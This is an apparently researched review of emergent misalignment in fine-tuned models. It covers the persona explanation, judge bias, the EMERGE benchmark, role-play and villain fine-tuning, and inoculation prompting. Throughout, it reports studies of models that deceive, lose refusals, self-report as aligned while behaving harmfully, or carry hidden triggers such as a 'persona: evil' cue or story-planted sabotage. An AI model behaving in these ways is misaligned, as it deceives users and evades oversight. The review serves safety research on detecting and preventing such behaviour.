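Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments on Llama 3.1 8B in *Position*, a paper arguing that research into human-like misbehaviour in AI needs stronger evidence. They collected 1,200 answers from each model and excluded the incoherent ones. Of the rest, 54 of 918 (5.88%) were misaligned after training on unpopular tastes, and 47 of 1,039 (4.52%) after training on scatological answers. For comparison, they cite a rate of 4.01% from another group's work with deliberately misaligned code. After training on unpopular tastes, nearly a quarter of all answers were incoherent, which suggests that the training had done some general damage to the model.

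### Why poor taste might spread

On the persona account, these results come from the kind of speaker the examples imply. A commenter on Bostock's post argued that people who say "dog poo" when asked what one might find on a pavement are a little more likely than average to misbehave elsewhere. A commenter on Woodruff's post imagined somebody naming an unfashionable band with a smirk, to get a reaction. An edgy speaker like this fits the swearing experiment well, but fits Woodruff's mild, carefully explained tastes less well, because someone who sincerely likes polka remixes isn't obviously malicious.

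Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied persona features inside four open models. After fine-tuning on harmful advice, features for sarcasm became more active and features for empathetic language became less active. The researchers then strengthened about 30 suspicious features per model, one at a time. Only 20% of them caused misalignment, and a feature's increase in activity during training did not predict whether strengthening it would do so, which suggests that sarcasm may often accompany misalignment without causing it.

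Other commenters thought that what matters is how far the training answers depart from the model's usual output. (The distance account concerns something else, namely how closely a new question resembles the training prompts.) An assistant would rarely volunteer insecure code, unpopular tastes or scatology, whereas secure code and popular tastes are normal for it. Training software measures this kind of surprise as loss. If the loss is *L* nats per token, the model gave the actual next token a typical probability of

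*p* = e^(−*L*)

Bostock's control data started at a loss of about 3 nats, or a probability of roughly 1 in 20. The scatological data started at about 6 nats, or 1 in 400, so training had to change the model more. Another reader rewrote the scatological answers in mystical language, so that a farmer spreading manure became consciousness fertilising itself. These answers started at about 7 nats, or 1 in 1,100, yet they caused less misalignment than the originals. The figures are rough, but they count against the idea that surprise alone causes the misalignment.

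A third possibility is that further training weakens the earlier safety training. On its own, this doesn't explain why training on popular tastes or ordinary answers did less harm, since that was further training too. The models that Betley and colleagues trained to stop refusing harmful requests also didn't turn broadly malicious. The weakening might still depend on how much the new data changes the model, and the incoherence in Llama's answers is consistent with that. Gupta and colleagues don't settle on a cause. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a different kind of damage, in which fine-tuning on harmful data makes a model worse at portraying distinct characters, which would be a serious fault in a model meant for fiction.

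These explanations can be combined. One commenter suggested that the training data contains so many conversations with chat assistants that the model represents this way of talking as unusual for an assistant. Training on it would then push the model towards a character that does talk this way, such as the evil version of ChatGPT that people try to bring out with trick prompts. In that case, surprise would matter because it is evidence of a bad speaker. The same commenter was uneasy that nearly the opposite theory, in which safety training fades because it was unfamiliar to begin with, sounded plausible too. That unease is justified, since researchers have run so few controls. For now the implied speaker seems the best explanation, mainly because it explains the difference between the swearing model's rudeness and the insecure-code model's villainy.

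### Bleak prose that a user requested

If the implied speaker matters most, even a very bleak passage written at a novelist's request should do little harm, unless the assistant addresses the novelist with the same contempt found in the story. A developer checking such training data should therefore read the assistant's opening remark and closing offer of revisions at least as carefully as the fiction between them.

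A commenter on Woodruff's post proposed a test of this that nobody appears to have run. The user would ask the assistant to name something it likes that many people dislike, so an unpopular answer would be what the user wanted. The commenter also suggested a setting where normal taste is reversed, such as a doom metal forum, where praising funeral doom is polite and praising Taylor Swift is provocative. If unpopular tastes did no harm in those settings, requested bleakness would look safer too.

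If the main risk comes from how far a passage departs from the model's usual output, putting a request before the passage helps only to the extent that it makes the passage predictable. A conventional ghost story is easy to predict from a request for one. Transgressive prose is harder to predict, because a good example may surprise even the person who asked for it. A developer could measure the model's loss on each passage before training and review the passages with the highest loss, although the mystical answers suggest that a high loss isn't dangerous in itself.

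If harmful behaviour comes from weakened safety training, the dark tone hardly matters, and several thousand cheerful romances might do as much harm as several thousand murder scenes. Training a second copy of the model on cheerful stories would test this explanation. If it is right, the obvious remedy would be to mix ordinary assistant conversations into the training data.

The most relevant evidence on dark writing comes from Vetter and colleagues. They ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated the features that cause misalignment, and the top documents contained recurring stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on model-written questions and answers derived from the same content did. Dark subject matter alone therefore doesn't explain the misalignment. The difference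 may be that the Assistant gave the material as its own answers, or that a model had phrased it, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Either way, a developer training on dark novels has a reason to be wary of converting them into question-and-answer pairs.

### Judges that mistake tone for harm

All these experiments rely on LLM judges, and tone can distort their scores. Hunter's first judge scored answers from 0 (completely misaligned) to 100, and gave 10 to an answer that told a bored user about the Svalbard Global Seed Vault in foul but enthusiastic language. Hunter switched to another judge and told it that profanity was acceptable and that only the substance counted. On a sample of the training answers, the new judge was less biased but still marked down harmless ones, particularly if they were gruff or sassy. It later gave 0 to an answer that rudely asked a bored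 user what was boring them and to a wish for the FBI's files on the rock band The Doors, the same score it gave to the demand to track down a woman.

A menacing tone would probably cause the same confusion. Suppose an assistant, in the voice of Poe's narrator, tells a bored user to walk to the old cemetery before dark and read the names. The suggestion is harmless, and some people would enjoy it. A cheerful suggestion to mix cleaning products could put someone in hospital. If a judge scores the cheerful answer higher, a developer who trusts the score may train away a good horror voice and keep the dangerous advice. Before relying on a judge, the developer could have it score plain and grim versions of the same harmless answers and compare the results.

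Even without a bias against tone, the scores are sensitive to how the judging is done. Gupta and colleagues note that the usual instructions tell the judge the evaluator is worried the model might be harmful, which may encourage the judge to find harm. They also rescored the same answers from their two models in several ways. An answer normally counts as misaligned if it scores below 30, but judges often give round numbers, so it matters whether a score of exactly 30 counts.

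| Scoring method | Borderline scores | Unpopular tastes | Scatological answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, single score | Excluded | 3.72% | 3.15% |
| GPT-4o mini, single score | Included | 9.62% | 6.78% |
| GPT-4o mini, weighted average | Either | 5.88% | 4.52% |
| GPT-5 mini, single score | Excluded | 8.02% | 5.18% |
| GPT-5 mini, single score | Included | 12.87% | 7.18% |

The weighted average counts every score the judge might have given in proportion to its probability, so it rarely falls exactly on the boundary. Changing the method more than triples the rate for unpopular tastes, even though the answers are the same. Woodruff's 15.9% and the 5.88% from Llama would therefore be hard to compare even if they came from the same model. Comparing a model with its control under the same judge is more reliable, provided the two don't differ in a way that biases the judge, as swearing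 does.

Probes, which are simple detectors that read a model's activations, can also mistake honest responses for deception. Gupta and colleagues tested two probes that other researchers had trained to recognise deception. Both wrongly flagged 87% to 100% of honest responses in several categories, including open sarcasm and an actor reciting a scripted lie.

Asking a model whether it is aligned is not a reliable way to find out. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting models described themselves as misaligned, but others gave harmful answers while identifying themselves as aligned AI systems.

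### Scoring behaviours separately

EMERGE, a benchmark that Domingues and colleagues released in 2026, scores answers on eight specific behaviours rather than on whether they seem misaligned in general. The behaviours are deception, sycophancy, hallucination (made-up facts), discrimination, abusive content, hostility to humanity, dangerous content, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each has about 400 test items and its own scoring instructions. For deception, the judge receives the true fact and checks whether the answer contradicts it, so tone is less likely to affect the score.

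The benchmark compares each fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning. If *r* is the rate of a behaviour before and *r*′ the rate after, the shift is

Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

For example, a rise in deception from 10% to 28% gives 0.18 / 0.90 = 0.2, so the model has moved a fifth of the way from its starting rate to 100%. Domingues and colleagues also fine-tune control models, nearly all on the same prompts with well-behaved answers. They score coherence separately and test knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following to distinguish a model that has become deceptive from one that has only become worse at answering.

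They applied this to eight open models and thirteen training datasets. Many pairs of the resulting models had identical misalignment rates on the eight questions from the insecure-code experiment, but in 68% of those pairs, the two models' shifts differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour. Scores on the eight questions accounted for 76% of the variation in abusive content but only 28% of the variation in deception. The standard test is therefore good at detecting abuse, which is already obvious when a model's voice is crude, but poor at detecting deception. This matters to anyone worried about tone because a polite voice can hide deception.

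If training on bleak prose changed only an assistant's voice, its scores for deception, sycophancy and dangerous content should stay about the same. A rise in deception would suggest a more serious change than a gloomy tone. A rise in abusive content is more ambiguous. The judge might be misclassifying grim language as abuse, but the assistant might also have started insulting people, which a developer shouldn't dismiss as style. EMERGE relies on LLM judges, and only one person labelled the answers used to check them. It also has no score for tone, so the developer would need to add one, perhaps by asking readers to rate how ominous the assistant's answers to ordinary requests, such as recipes, sound before and after training.

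Nobody has yet published such a profile for a change of tone. The EMERGE collection includes the unpopular tastes and the scatological answers, but Domingues and colleagues did not use either in their first set of tests. To measure only behaviour that has spread, EMERGE removes test questions on the same subject as the training data. After training on stories, however, this would exclude questions about books and films, which are common in a writing product and are also where a hidden trigger might lie.

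The results may also depend heavily on the model. The average shift across all behaviours and datasets was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, but only 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, the two newest models in the study. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning method had little effect on Qwen3.8 because of its unusual architecture, so its low score may not mean that it resists such shifts. The experiments on swearing, taste and scatology all used older models, and a developer who repeated them on a current one might find a much weaker effect.

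## Playing a dark character and becoming one

A model that plays a villain has to state the villain's beliefs, argue for his aims and answer questions as he would, sometimes for a whole conversation. Fine-tuning on many such answers might teach the model a role it can drop afterwards, or it might change the assistant's own character. So far, the outcome seems to depend largely on whether the training examples present the dark character as a named role, as somebody in a story, or as the assistant itself.

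### What a model treats as true in a role

A model playing Charles Darwin will say that an invisible aether carries light waves, as physicists of his time believed. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether the model also comes to treat such claims as true. They used 15 historical personas. Ten were real people, including Darwin, Marie Curie, Niccolò Machiavelli and Richard Nixon, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they had another model write 120 false statements that the persona would have believed, and 120 false ones on similar topics that the persona would have rejected. This let them tell whether the model accepted the persona's errors in particular or was ready to accept falsehoods in general.

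The main model was Llama 3.3 70B. In the lightest version of the experiment, the researchers only described the character in a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. In another version, they kept the system prompt and fine-tuned the model on 300 answers in the character's voice. These fine-tuned models answered questions about their identity in character 98.4% of the time.

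The researchers also tried character training, a more intensive method from *Open Character Training* (2025). The developer writes a short account of a character's voice and outlook, and trains the model to prefer answers that fit this account over its usual answers. The model then writes descriptions of itself as the character, and the developer trains it on them.

To measure what each model treated as true, Sturgeon and colleagues used a truth probe, which reads a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. They trained it on 800 true and 800 false statements. If *s* is the probe's score for a new statement, and *m*_F and *m*_T are the average scores for false and true statements, the calibrated score is

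*t* = (*s* − *m*_F) / (*m*_T − *m*_F)

A typical falsehood therefore scores 0 and a typical truth scores 1. Fine-tuning can change how a model represents truth, so the researchers trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model before comparing that model's scores with the original model's.

They also ran a challenge test. They inserted one of the persona's false claims as the model's previous reply, then had the user say that many experts disagree and ask if the model was sure. An LLM judge recorded whether the model defended the claim. In a related test, the user asked a question whose answer depended on the claim, and the judge checked whether the model reasoned as if the claim were true.

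For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned another copy of Llama on bad medical advice until it showed emergent misalignment. They measured its truth scores on statements that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible.

| Training | Rise in truth score | Defended false claims | Reasoned from false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
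| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Role-play fine-tuning hardly changed the truth scores, and the model usually backed down when challenged, often while staying in character. Character training fell between role-play fine-tuning and emergent misalignment on the probe, but its effect on behaviour was close to that of emergent misalignment. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, whereas emergent misalignment partly changes the model's view of the world.

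The amount of training doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama on 7,049 answers in the voice of Ada Lovelace, the same number as in the medical dataset, it defended her false beliefs 3.3% of the time. The misaligned model it was compared with defended its false claims 45.8% of the time. But the probe's truth score for Lovelace's beliefs rose by 0.17, so long role-play training may raise that score more than short training does.

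The 56% is harder to interpret than the 0.28 because it covers 13 kinds of false statement, including errors about geography, which the misaligned models also readily defended. That looks more like general stubbornness than a belief that atrocities were justified. The change on the probe was more specific. Scores rose by only 0.01 for ordinary factual errors and 0.03 for statements endorsing violence, so even the misaligned model had not come to treat cruelty in general as right.

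The low figure for role-play may partly reflect good acting. The instructions for Darwin describe him as modest and willing to admit uncertainty, so a model playing him well should give way when told that experts disagree. But modesty can't fully explain the figure, because the role-play models defended true statements 64.9% of the time.

Probes may not measure belief either. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is. Role-play fine-tuning raised the average score of the personas' false beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43. The probe must therefore have scored these beliefs well above ordinary falsehoods before training, perhaps because they sound plausible.

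A bigger limitation for dark fiction is that these personas were not villains. The researchers tested Machiavelli and Nixon on factual errors of their times, not on a willingness to manipulate or lie. A wider set of 30 personas included the wizard Saruman and the murderous computer HAL 9000, but they were tested on statements about what is true in their fictional worlds. The persona's instructions also stayed in place during the tests, so the results don't show how the assistant behaves after the role ends.

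A model can keep track of the truth and still be dishonest, just as a con man knows that the house he is selling doesn't belong to him. It could learn to deceive users without any change in its truth scores, so a developer needs to test its behavior as well as its beliefs.

### Villains and refusals

Yi and colleagues found that released assistants tend to play villains poorly, which gives developers of role-play products a reason to fine-tune models for these roles. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 95 copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each on the lines of a single character, and measured how often they refused harmful requests. The original model refused 98.46% of the requests in a standard test set, while the copies refused 74.78% on average.

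The loss was greatest for villains. The copy trained as Freddy Krueger, the killer in the *Nightmare on Elm Street* films, refused 23.5% of harmful requests, and the copy trained as Gaston, the vain hunter from Disney's *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%. The copy trained as Stephen Hawking refused 88.9%, and one trained as a dutiful Queen Catherine refused 94.0%. All the copies went through the same kind of training, so the general effects of fine-tuning can't easily explain the gap between Krueger and Hawking.

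Refusal is a crude measure, though, because the judge checked only whether an answer explicitly rejected the request. If Krueger responds to a question about explosives with a taunt and no instructions, that counts as a failure to refuse. Some of his apparent loss of safety may therefore come from staying in character rather than from giving harmful help. Each copy of the model also learned only one character, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to an assistant that plays Krueger for one user and helps the next with a tax return.

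Zhao and colleagues propose a remedy called Safety-Aware Role-Play Fine-Tuning, or SaRFT. It looks for the training examples that are most likely to weaken a model's safety, and the choice depends on the character. The original model first receives instructions to play the character. It then receives a harsher version, which also tells it to be dishonest and to ignore moral and legal limits. For a prompt *x* and a reply *y*, SaRFT calculates

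*s*_role = log [π_role(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)]

*s*_unsafe = log [π_unsafe(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)]

Here π_role and π_unsafe are the probabilities of the reply under the two sets of instructions, and π_ref is its probability with no instructions. SaRFT flags the example if *s*_unsafe is greater than *s*_role. Both scores have the same denominator, so in effect it flags replies that an unscrupulous version of the character would be more likely to give than the ordinary version. It flagged about 40% of Krueger's examples and 20% of Hawking's. Gaston's flagged lines tended to be more abrasive and exaggerated than the rest.

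The training software then minimises

*L* = *L*_CE + λ*L*_KL

The first term, *L*_CE, falls as the model gets better at reproducing the character's lines. The second, *L*_KL, grows as the model's probabilities on the flagged examples move away from those of the original model, and λ sets the weight of this term. The model therefore learns the character from all the examples but is pushed to stay close to the original model on the flagged ones. This table gives the average refusal rates for ten characters on three sets of harmful requests.

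| Model | Original | Ordinary role-play fine-tuning | SaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.06% | 72.97% | 87.08% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.31% | 81.31% | 91.98% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.10% | 91.44% | 95.15% |

SaRFT recovered more than half of the lost refusals in each model, and the models played their characters about as well as before. When Zhao and colleagues applied the same penalty to randomly chosen examples, Llama still refused 82.86% of the requests. About 70% of the improvement therefore came from keeping the model close to its original behaviour on some of the data, not from the choice of examples. A developer who can't run the full method could still get much of the benefit by using random examples. Zhao and colleagues tested no model with more than 9 billion parameters, so larger models might lose less or recover more.

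Role-play data doesn't have to reduce refusals. In the *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026), fine-tuning on role-play raised an 8-billion-parameter model's refusal score on adversarial requests from 42.49 to 73.51. The report credits the training data with teaching the model to refuse high-risk dialogue. This model started with far more room for improvement than Llama, so the two results don't conflict. They suggest that a role-play dataset should include scenes where the character, or the assistant behind it, declines to help with real harm.

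### When the assistant itself has the trait

Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, gave models dark traits without a named role or a story. The Dark Triad is psychologists' name for narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people for gain). The researchers fine-tuned models to answer questionnaires that measure these traits in people, responding as an extreme scorer would. In each training example, the user asked how the model would respond to a statement, and the model replied that it would strongly agree or strongly disagree. The Machiavellian dataset contained only 36 statements.

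The researchers trained versions of seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, and tested them on a questionnaire that shared no items with the training data. The Machiavellian versions averaged 4.22 out of 5 for Machiavellianism, compared with 2.73 for the original models. They also endorsed harmful acts in 54.0% of dilemmas where the act is wrong under both rule-based and outcome-based ethics, up from 22.3%. In a game where a lie would earn the model money at another player's expense, they lied about 48% of the time, up from 34%.

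The questionnaire result is not very surprising, since a model that has learned to agree with one cynical statement will probably agree with another. The dilemmas and the game are better evidence of a broader change. But in both, models only had to choose between two actions, and they might choose differently in a long conversation with a user.

Lulla and colleagues also trained "light" models on the same statements with the opposite answers, and these scored lower than the original models on all three dark traits. Because the dark and light datasets contained the same cynical statements, the outcome depended on whether the assistant endorsed them rather than on the presence of dark text. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a model to discuss a murderer's reasoning, provided the assistant doesn't adopt that reasoning as its own.

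Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, used training answers more like those an assistant gives in daily use. They collected 6,000 ordinary questions each on health, careers and car maintenance. They told GPT-5 to answer as an evil assistant that wants to cause suffering, and fine-tuned the smaller models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on its answers. They also made datasets with an assistant that flatters the user and one that invents facts.

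The evil models were far more malicious than models trained on incorrect advice, and they kept their scores on a general knowledge test. The evil trait also carried over to subjects outside the training data, though more weakly than flattery or making things up did. The models trained on incorrect advice showed almost no misalignment, whereas similar advice had made GPT-4o broadly misaligned in OpenAI's experiments. Su and colleagues used smaller models and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed a clear intent to harm or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Either difference might explain why the results differ.

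The same approach can give a model better traits. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) invented an honest and kind character and had a model answer personality and values questionnaires in that character's voice. They turned the answers into a wider range of everyday scenes, added a small number of refusals, and fine-tuned other models on the result. These models generally resisted unfamiliar attacks better and refused fewer harmless requests than models that had mainly learned to refuse.

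### A named role and an unnamed one

In the historical role-play study, the system prompt identified the character as Darwin during both training and testing. Su and colleagues used a prompt to get evil answers from GPT-5, but their main training examples contained only the user's question and the reply. On the persona account, this difference should matter a great deal, because evil advice about a sore ankle reflects on the assistant when no other character is present, whereas Darwin's error about the aether reflects on Darwin.

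Su and colleagues tested something close to a named role. They fine-tuned models on 500 evil answers to questions that began with a cue, such as "persona: evil", and 500 good answers to the same questions without it. Without the cue, the models then behaved almost normally, and the Llama version refused 95% of malicious requests. When the cue was present and the request was phrased to suit the evil character, the Llama version gave usable harmful instructions 89% of the time.

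The cue kept the evil character out of ordinary conversations, but anyone who knew the cue could bring it back. This resembles the hidden misbehaviour that Dubiński and colleagues found after training on insecure code for teaching, so a writing assistant trained only on scenes that name the villain may carry the same risk. The 500 good answers probably also helped contain the evil character, and a dataset of only villains would lack them.

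Naming the role doesn't guarantee a shallow effect. Character training used the same named personas as ordinary role-play fine-tuning, yet the resulting models defended the personas' false beliefs more than four times as often. This is possibly because character training teaches the model to reject its usual answers in favour of the character's, while ordinary role-play fine-tuning only adds examples to imitate.

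Character training might also produce more convincing villains. *Open Character Training* compares two models' answers to a user who has had enough of their husband. A model trained on insecure code suggested a hitman. A model trained to have a malicious character sympathised, asked what felt suffocating about the marriage, and hinted that there might be no reason to continue it. The paper presents this as an anecdote, but a novelist would probably prefer the second villain. The second model's manner would also be much harder to detect if it reached users who wanted real advice.

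These studies also used different models, amounts of training and tests, so the way they present the character may not be the only reason their results differ.

### Stories in the prompt and in training

Horror and true crime often include first-person accounts by the killer. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Bad company corrupts good morals*, gave models prompts with negative narratives placed before standard questions about moral judgement. The narratives included 100 accounts of homicide adapted from real criminal cases. When the prompt contained first-person accounts of extreme violence, accuracy fell from 60% to 49% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 53% to 39% for Mistral-7B, a small open model. It hardly changed for Nemotron-49B, a larger model from Nvidia.

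The researchers also compared first-person narratives with third-person versions of the same events. The first-person versions disturbed the models' judgement more, by up to 18% in some settings. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model absorbs some of the narrator's values as it tries to stay consistent with the story.

The models read the narratives but were not trained on them, so their weights did not change and a new conversation without the narratives should start afresh. Lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean crueller judgement. The GPT models and DeepSeek-V3.2 became more tolerant of mild wrongdoing, but others, including Mistral-7B, became too strict and condemned harmless everyday behaviour. Part of the drop may also come from answering questions after a long, irrelevant text, because Yu and colleagues compared the narratives with no narrative. The comparison between first-person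 and third-person narratives largely avoids this problem.

It is unknown whether first-person fiction also has a stronger effect in training, because no published experiment appears to have tested an assistant's character after training on horror, true crime or villain fiction. The work on Krueger used a horror character, but it measured refusals, not behaviour such as deception or cruelty towards users.

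*Story Imprinting* (2026) comes closest to testing fiction itself. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 model-written stories in which one human character asks another for advice. In most of the stories, the adviser is harmless. In the sabotage stories, the conversation begins politely and the adviser gives good advice until a particular trigger appears, then turns to sabotage. The researchers then tested the fine-tuned assistant in twelve situations that the stories had not covered, with another model playing the user. When the trigger appeared, the assistant often sabotaged the user, even when only about 100 of the training stories (1.7%) contained sabotage.

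At least in fine-tuning, an assistant can therefore pick up a bad character's traits even when he appears only in a story. *Story Imprinting* attributes the effect to assistants absorbing traits from human characters who resemble them. These advisers did the assistant's job of answering questions for someone who needed help. Most murderers in fiction don't do that job. Poe's narrator, for example, talks only about himself, and nobody in the story comes to him for advice.

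Hannibal Lecter, the imprisoned psychiatrist and murderer in Thomas Harris's novel *The Silence of the Lambs* (1988), is a more worrying case. He answers an FBI trainee's questions politely and expertly while manipulating her for his own ends. If resemblance matters as much as the experiment suggests, a few hundred scenes with advisers like Lecter could affect an assistant more than many more scenes of stabbings. A developer fine-tuning on crime fiction could look for such characters first. The developer could then test the assistant in long conversations that begin with good advice, because a single question would probably have missed the sabotage.

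## Framing dark examples during fine-tuning

A developer fine-tuning an assistant on horror scenes has to decide what comes before each scene, such as a novelist's request, a standing instruction or an unrelated question. No published experiment seems to have tested the effect of this choice with horror, but researchers have tested it with insecure code, bad advice, abusive forum posts and harmless quirks such as writing in capitals.

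### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, the developer asks for the unwanted behaviour during training and stops asking afterwards. Two groups arrived at the idea independently and published it in October 2025. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, worked mainly with GPT-4.1, while Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, used mostly small open models. The method has five steps:

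1. Choose the trait that the model should not learn from the data.
2. Write a short instruction that makes the model show this trait before any training.
3. Add the instruction to the prompt of each training example, and leave the replies as they are.
4. Fine-tune the model as usual.
5. Leave the instruction out when people use the model.

A training pair (*x*, *y*) becomes (*x*′, *y*), where *x*′ is the original prompt plus an instruction that calls for the trait shown in *y*. When the prompt calls for the trait, the model can learn to produce the reply without adopting the trait as a default.

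Tan and colleagues first tried this on school maths problems with correct answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 also answered unrelated questions in Spanish and in capitals. When the system prompt during training read "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. When the prompt contained an instruction about capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. However, the instruction about Spanish also made GPT-4.1 learn the capitals less well.

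Tan and colleagues then added the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: the insecure code, a set of answers that cheat on their tasks, and Woodruff's unpopular tastes. The instruction almost eliminated the broad misalignment in all three cases, but the model kept the narrow habit it had learned, such as writing insecure code. It worked even for the unpopular tastes, such as liking recorder solos, which are not malicious. They suggest that the model infers ill intent from such examples and that the instruction accounts for that intent.

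The meaning of the instruction mattered. For insecure code, an instruction that described subtle errors worked about as well as the one about malice. A similarly worded instruction that did not mention errors did not work, and neither did a meaningless string of characters.

### Choosing the instruction

Wichers and colleagues tested four datasets that each taught something useful along with something unwanted. The one most like dark writing came from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The researchers kept replies that were both persuasive and abusive, and fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on 24,000 of them. They wanted the model to learn to be persuasive without becoming abusive.

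Four of the five instructions tested, including "Write a very mean and disrespectful response to this post", made the model less abusive than the comparison method did. The fifth, which asked for a reply that would trigger a moderation system, did not. The comparison method trains on the data unchanged and asks for politeness only when people use the model. The four successful instructions also made the model slightly more persuasive, though the LLM judge may have rated polite replies as more persuasive because they were polite.

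A developer can predict to some extent which instructions will work by trying them on the model before training. Instructions that bring out more of the unwanted behaviour at that stage tend to prevent it better when used in training. Wichers and colleagues found correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they examined. In the fifth, no instruction brought out the behaviour, so the test didn't help. Small wording changes can also matter. In a dataset that taught a model to agree with users, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

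This is a problem when a model won't show the trait on request. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, fine-tuned a safety-trained model on data containing hate speech. The model refused when instructed to produce hate speech, and inoculation failed to stop it from learning to do so. Horror might raise a milder version of this problem. Assistants tend to replace a villain's subtle malevolence with plain aggression, so an instruction to be menacing might protect against that aggression but not against the quiet threats of a well-written murderer.

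Riché and colleagues propose training a small, detachable set of weights, called an adapter, on the unwanted trait alone. The developer attaches it to the model, keeps it fixed during the main fine-tuning, and then discards it. This suppressed the hate speech. Adapters also gave a better average balance between keeping wanted traits and suppressing unwanted ones across nine test cases, but the uncertainty was too large to say how much better.

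### How training carries over to ordinary use

Wichers and colleagues offer a simple model of what inoculation does. Let *T*(*M*, *C*) be how strongly a model *M* shows a trait in a context *C*. The model is *M*₀ before training and *M*₁ after training with the instruction. *C*₀ is ordinary use and *C*ₛ is the same situation with the instruction present. The share of the training effect that carries over to ordinary use is

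*k* = [*T*(*M*₁, *C*₀) − *T*(*M*₀, *C*₀)] / [*T*(*M*₁, *C*ₛ) − *T*(*M*₀, *C*ₛ)]

If training brings the model all the way to the level of the trait in the data, *T*\*, then *T*(*M*₁, *C*ₛ) = *T*\* and

*T*(*M*₁, *C*₀) − *T*(*M*₀, *C*₀) = *k* × [*T*\* − *T*(*M*₀, *C*ₛ)]

Fine-tuning changes the model's behavior in ordinary use only to the extent that the examples show more of the trait than the instruction already produces, because the model has only that difference to learn.

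Suppose a developer has horror scenes in which the assistant often adds a menacing remark to the user. The developer wants the model to learn the scenes' atmosphere but not the menace towards users, and trains it with the instruction "Be menacing". The numbers in this example are invented, on a scale from 0 to 100, with *k* = 0.9.

| Trait in replies to writing requests | Before training | Before training, with the instruction | In the training data | After ordinary training | After inoculation |
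|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menace towards the user | 2 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 11 |
| Atmosphere of the story | 30 | 70 | 80 | 80 | 39 |

Menace rises by only 0.9 × (60 − 50) = 9 points, as the developer wanted. But the instruction also made the untrained model's stories more atmospheric, so atmosphere rises by only 9 points too, and the model learns little of the intended skill. With an instruction that brought out the menace but left atmosphere at 30, atmosphere could have risen by 45 points.

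Wichers and colleagues observed both outcomes in GPT-4.1 mini. When they trained it on playful, brief answers and asked for brevity, it learned nearly all of the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. When they trained it on empathetic, playful answers and asked for playfulness, it learned neither trait, presumably because playful answers tend to be empathetic too. Across 32 measurements, *k* was consistently close to 1. The theoretical model is only a rough guide, since it comes from simple traits and doesn't explain why one verb works better than another. But it suggests that an instruction for horror data should describe contempt for the user but not darkness, which the developer wants to keep.

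### Why asking for a trait prevents it

Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the training replies less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model's general behaviour. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, tested this account and compared inoculation with preventative steering, which puts the unwanted trait directly into the model's activations during training. If *h* is the model's activations at some layer and *v* is the persona vector for the trait, the developer replaces *h* with

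*h*′ = *h* + ε*v*

where ε sets the strength. After training, the developer stops adding the vector.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on deliberately evil answers written in capitals. Without any protection, the model scored 91.9 out of 100 for evil and wrote 99.4% in capitals. The researchers then tried inoculation and steering, each at a strength that let the model learn about half of the capitals. Inoculation reduced the evil score to 31.5, and steering reduced it to 37.5. Stronger settings removed nearly all of the evil but also stopped the model from learning the capitals, which have nothing to do with evil. A model trained on horror scenes could therefore fail to learn some of their craft, even if the developer's instruction never mentions craft.

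To check whether the replies became less surprising, Grant and colleagues measured the loss on evil training data before any fine-tuning. Instructions to be evil reduced the loss from 3.70 to 3.36 nats per token, which raised the typical probability of a token from about 1 in 41 to 1 in 29. Neutral instructions did not reduce the loss, and they gave almost no protection. These results fit Tan and colleagues' account.

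Steering must work at least partly in another way, because at an effective strength it raised the loss to 3.97. Ordinary training on evil answers pushes the model's activations towards the evil vector. Inoculation reduced that push to nearly zero, whereas steering reversed it, probably because steering adds more evil than is needed to fit the examples and training compensates. When the researchers reversed the push without steering, the model scored only 0.5 for evil after training on evil answers, compared with 90.0 normally. But removing the push left the score at 89.6, and removing it during inoculation did not weaken inoculation. Reversing the push can therefore protect the model, but inoculation doesn't work by reducing it.

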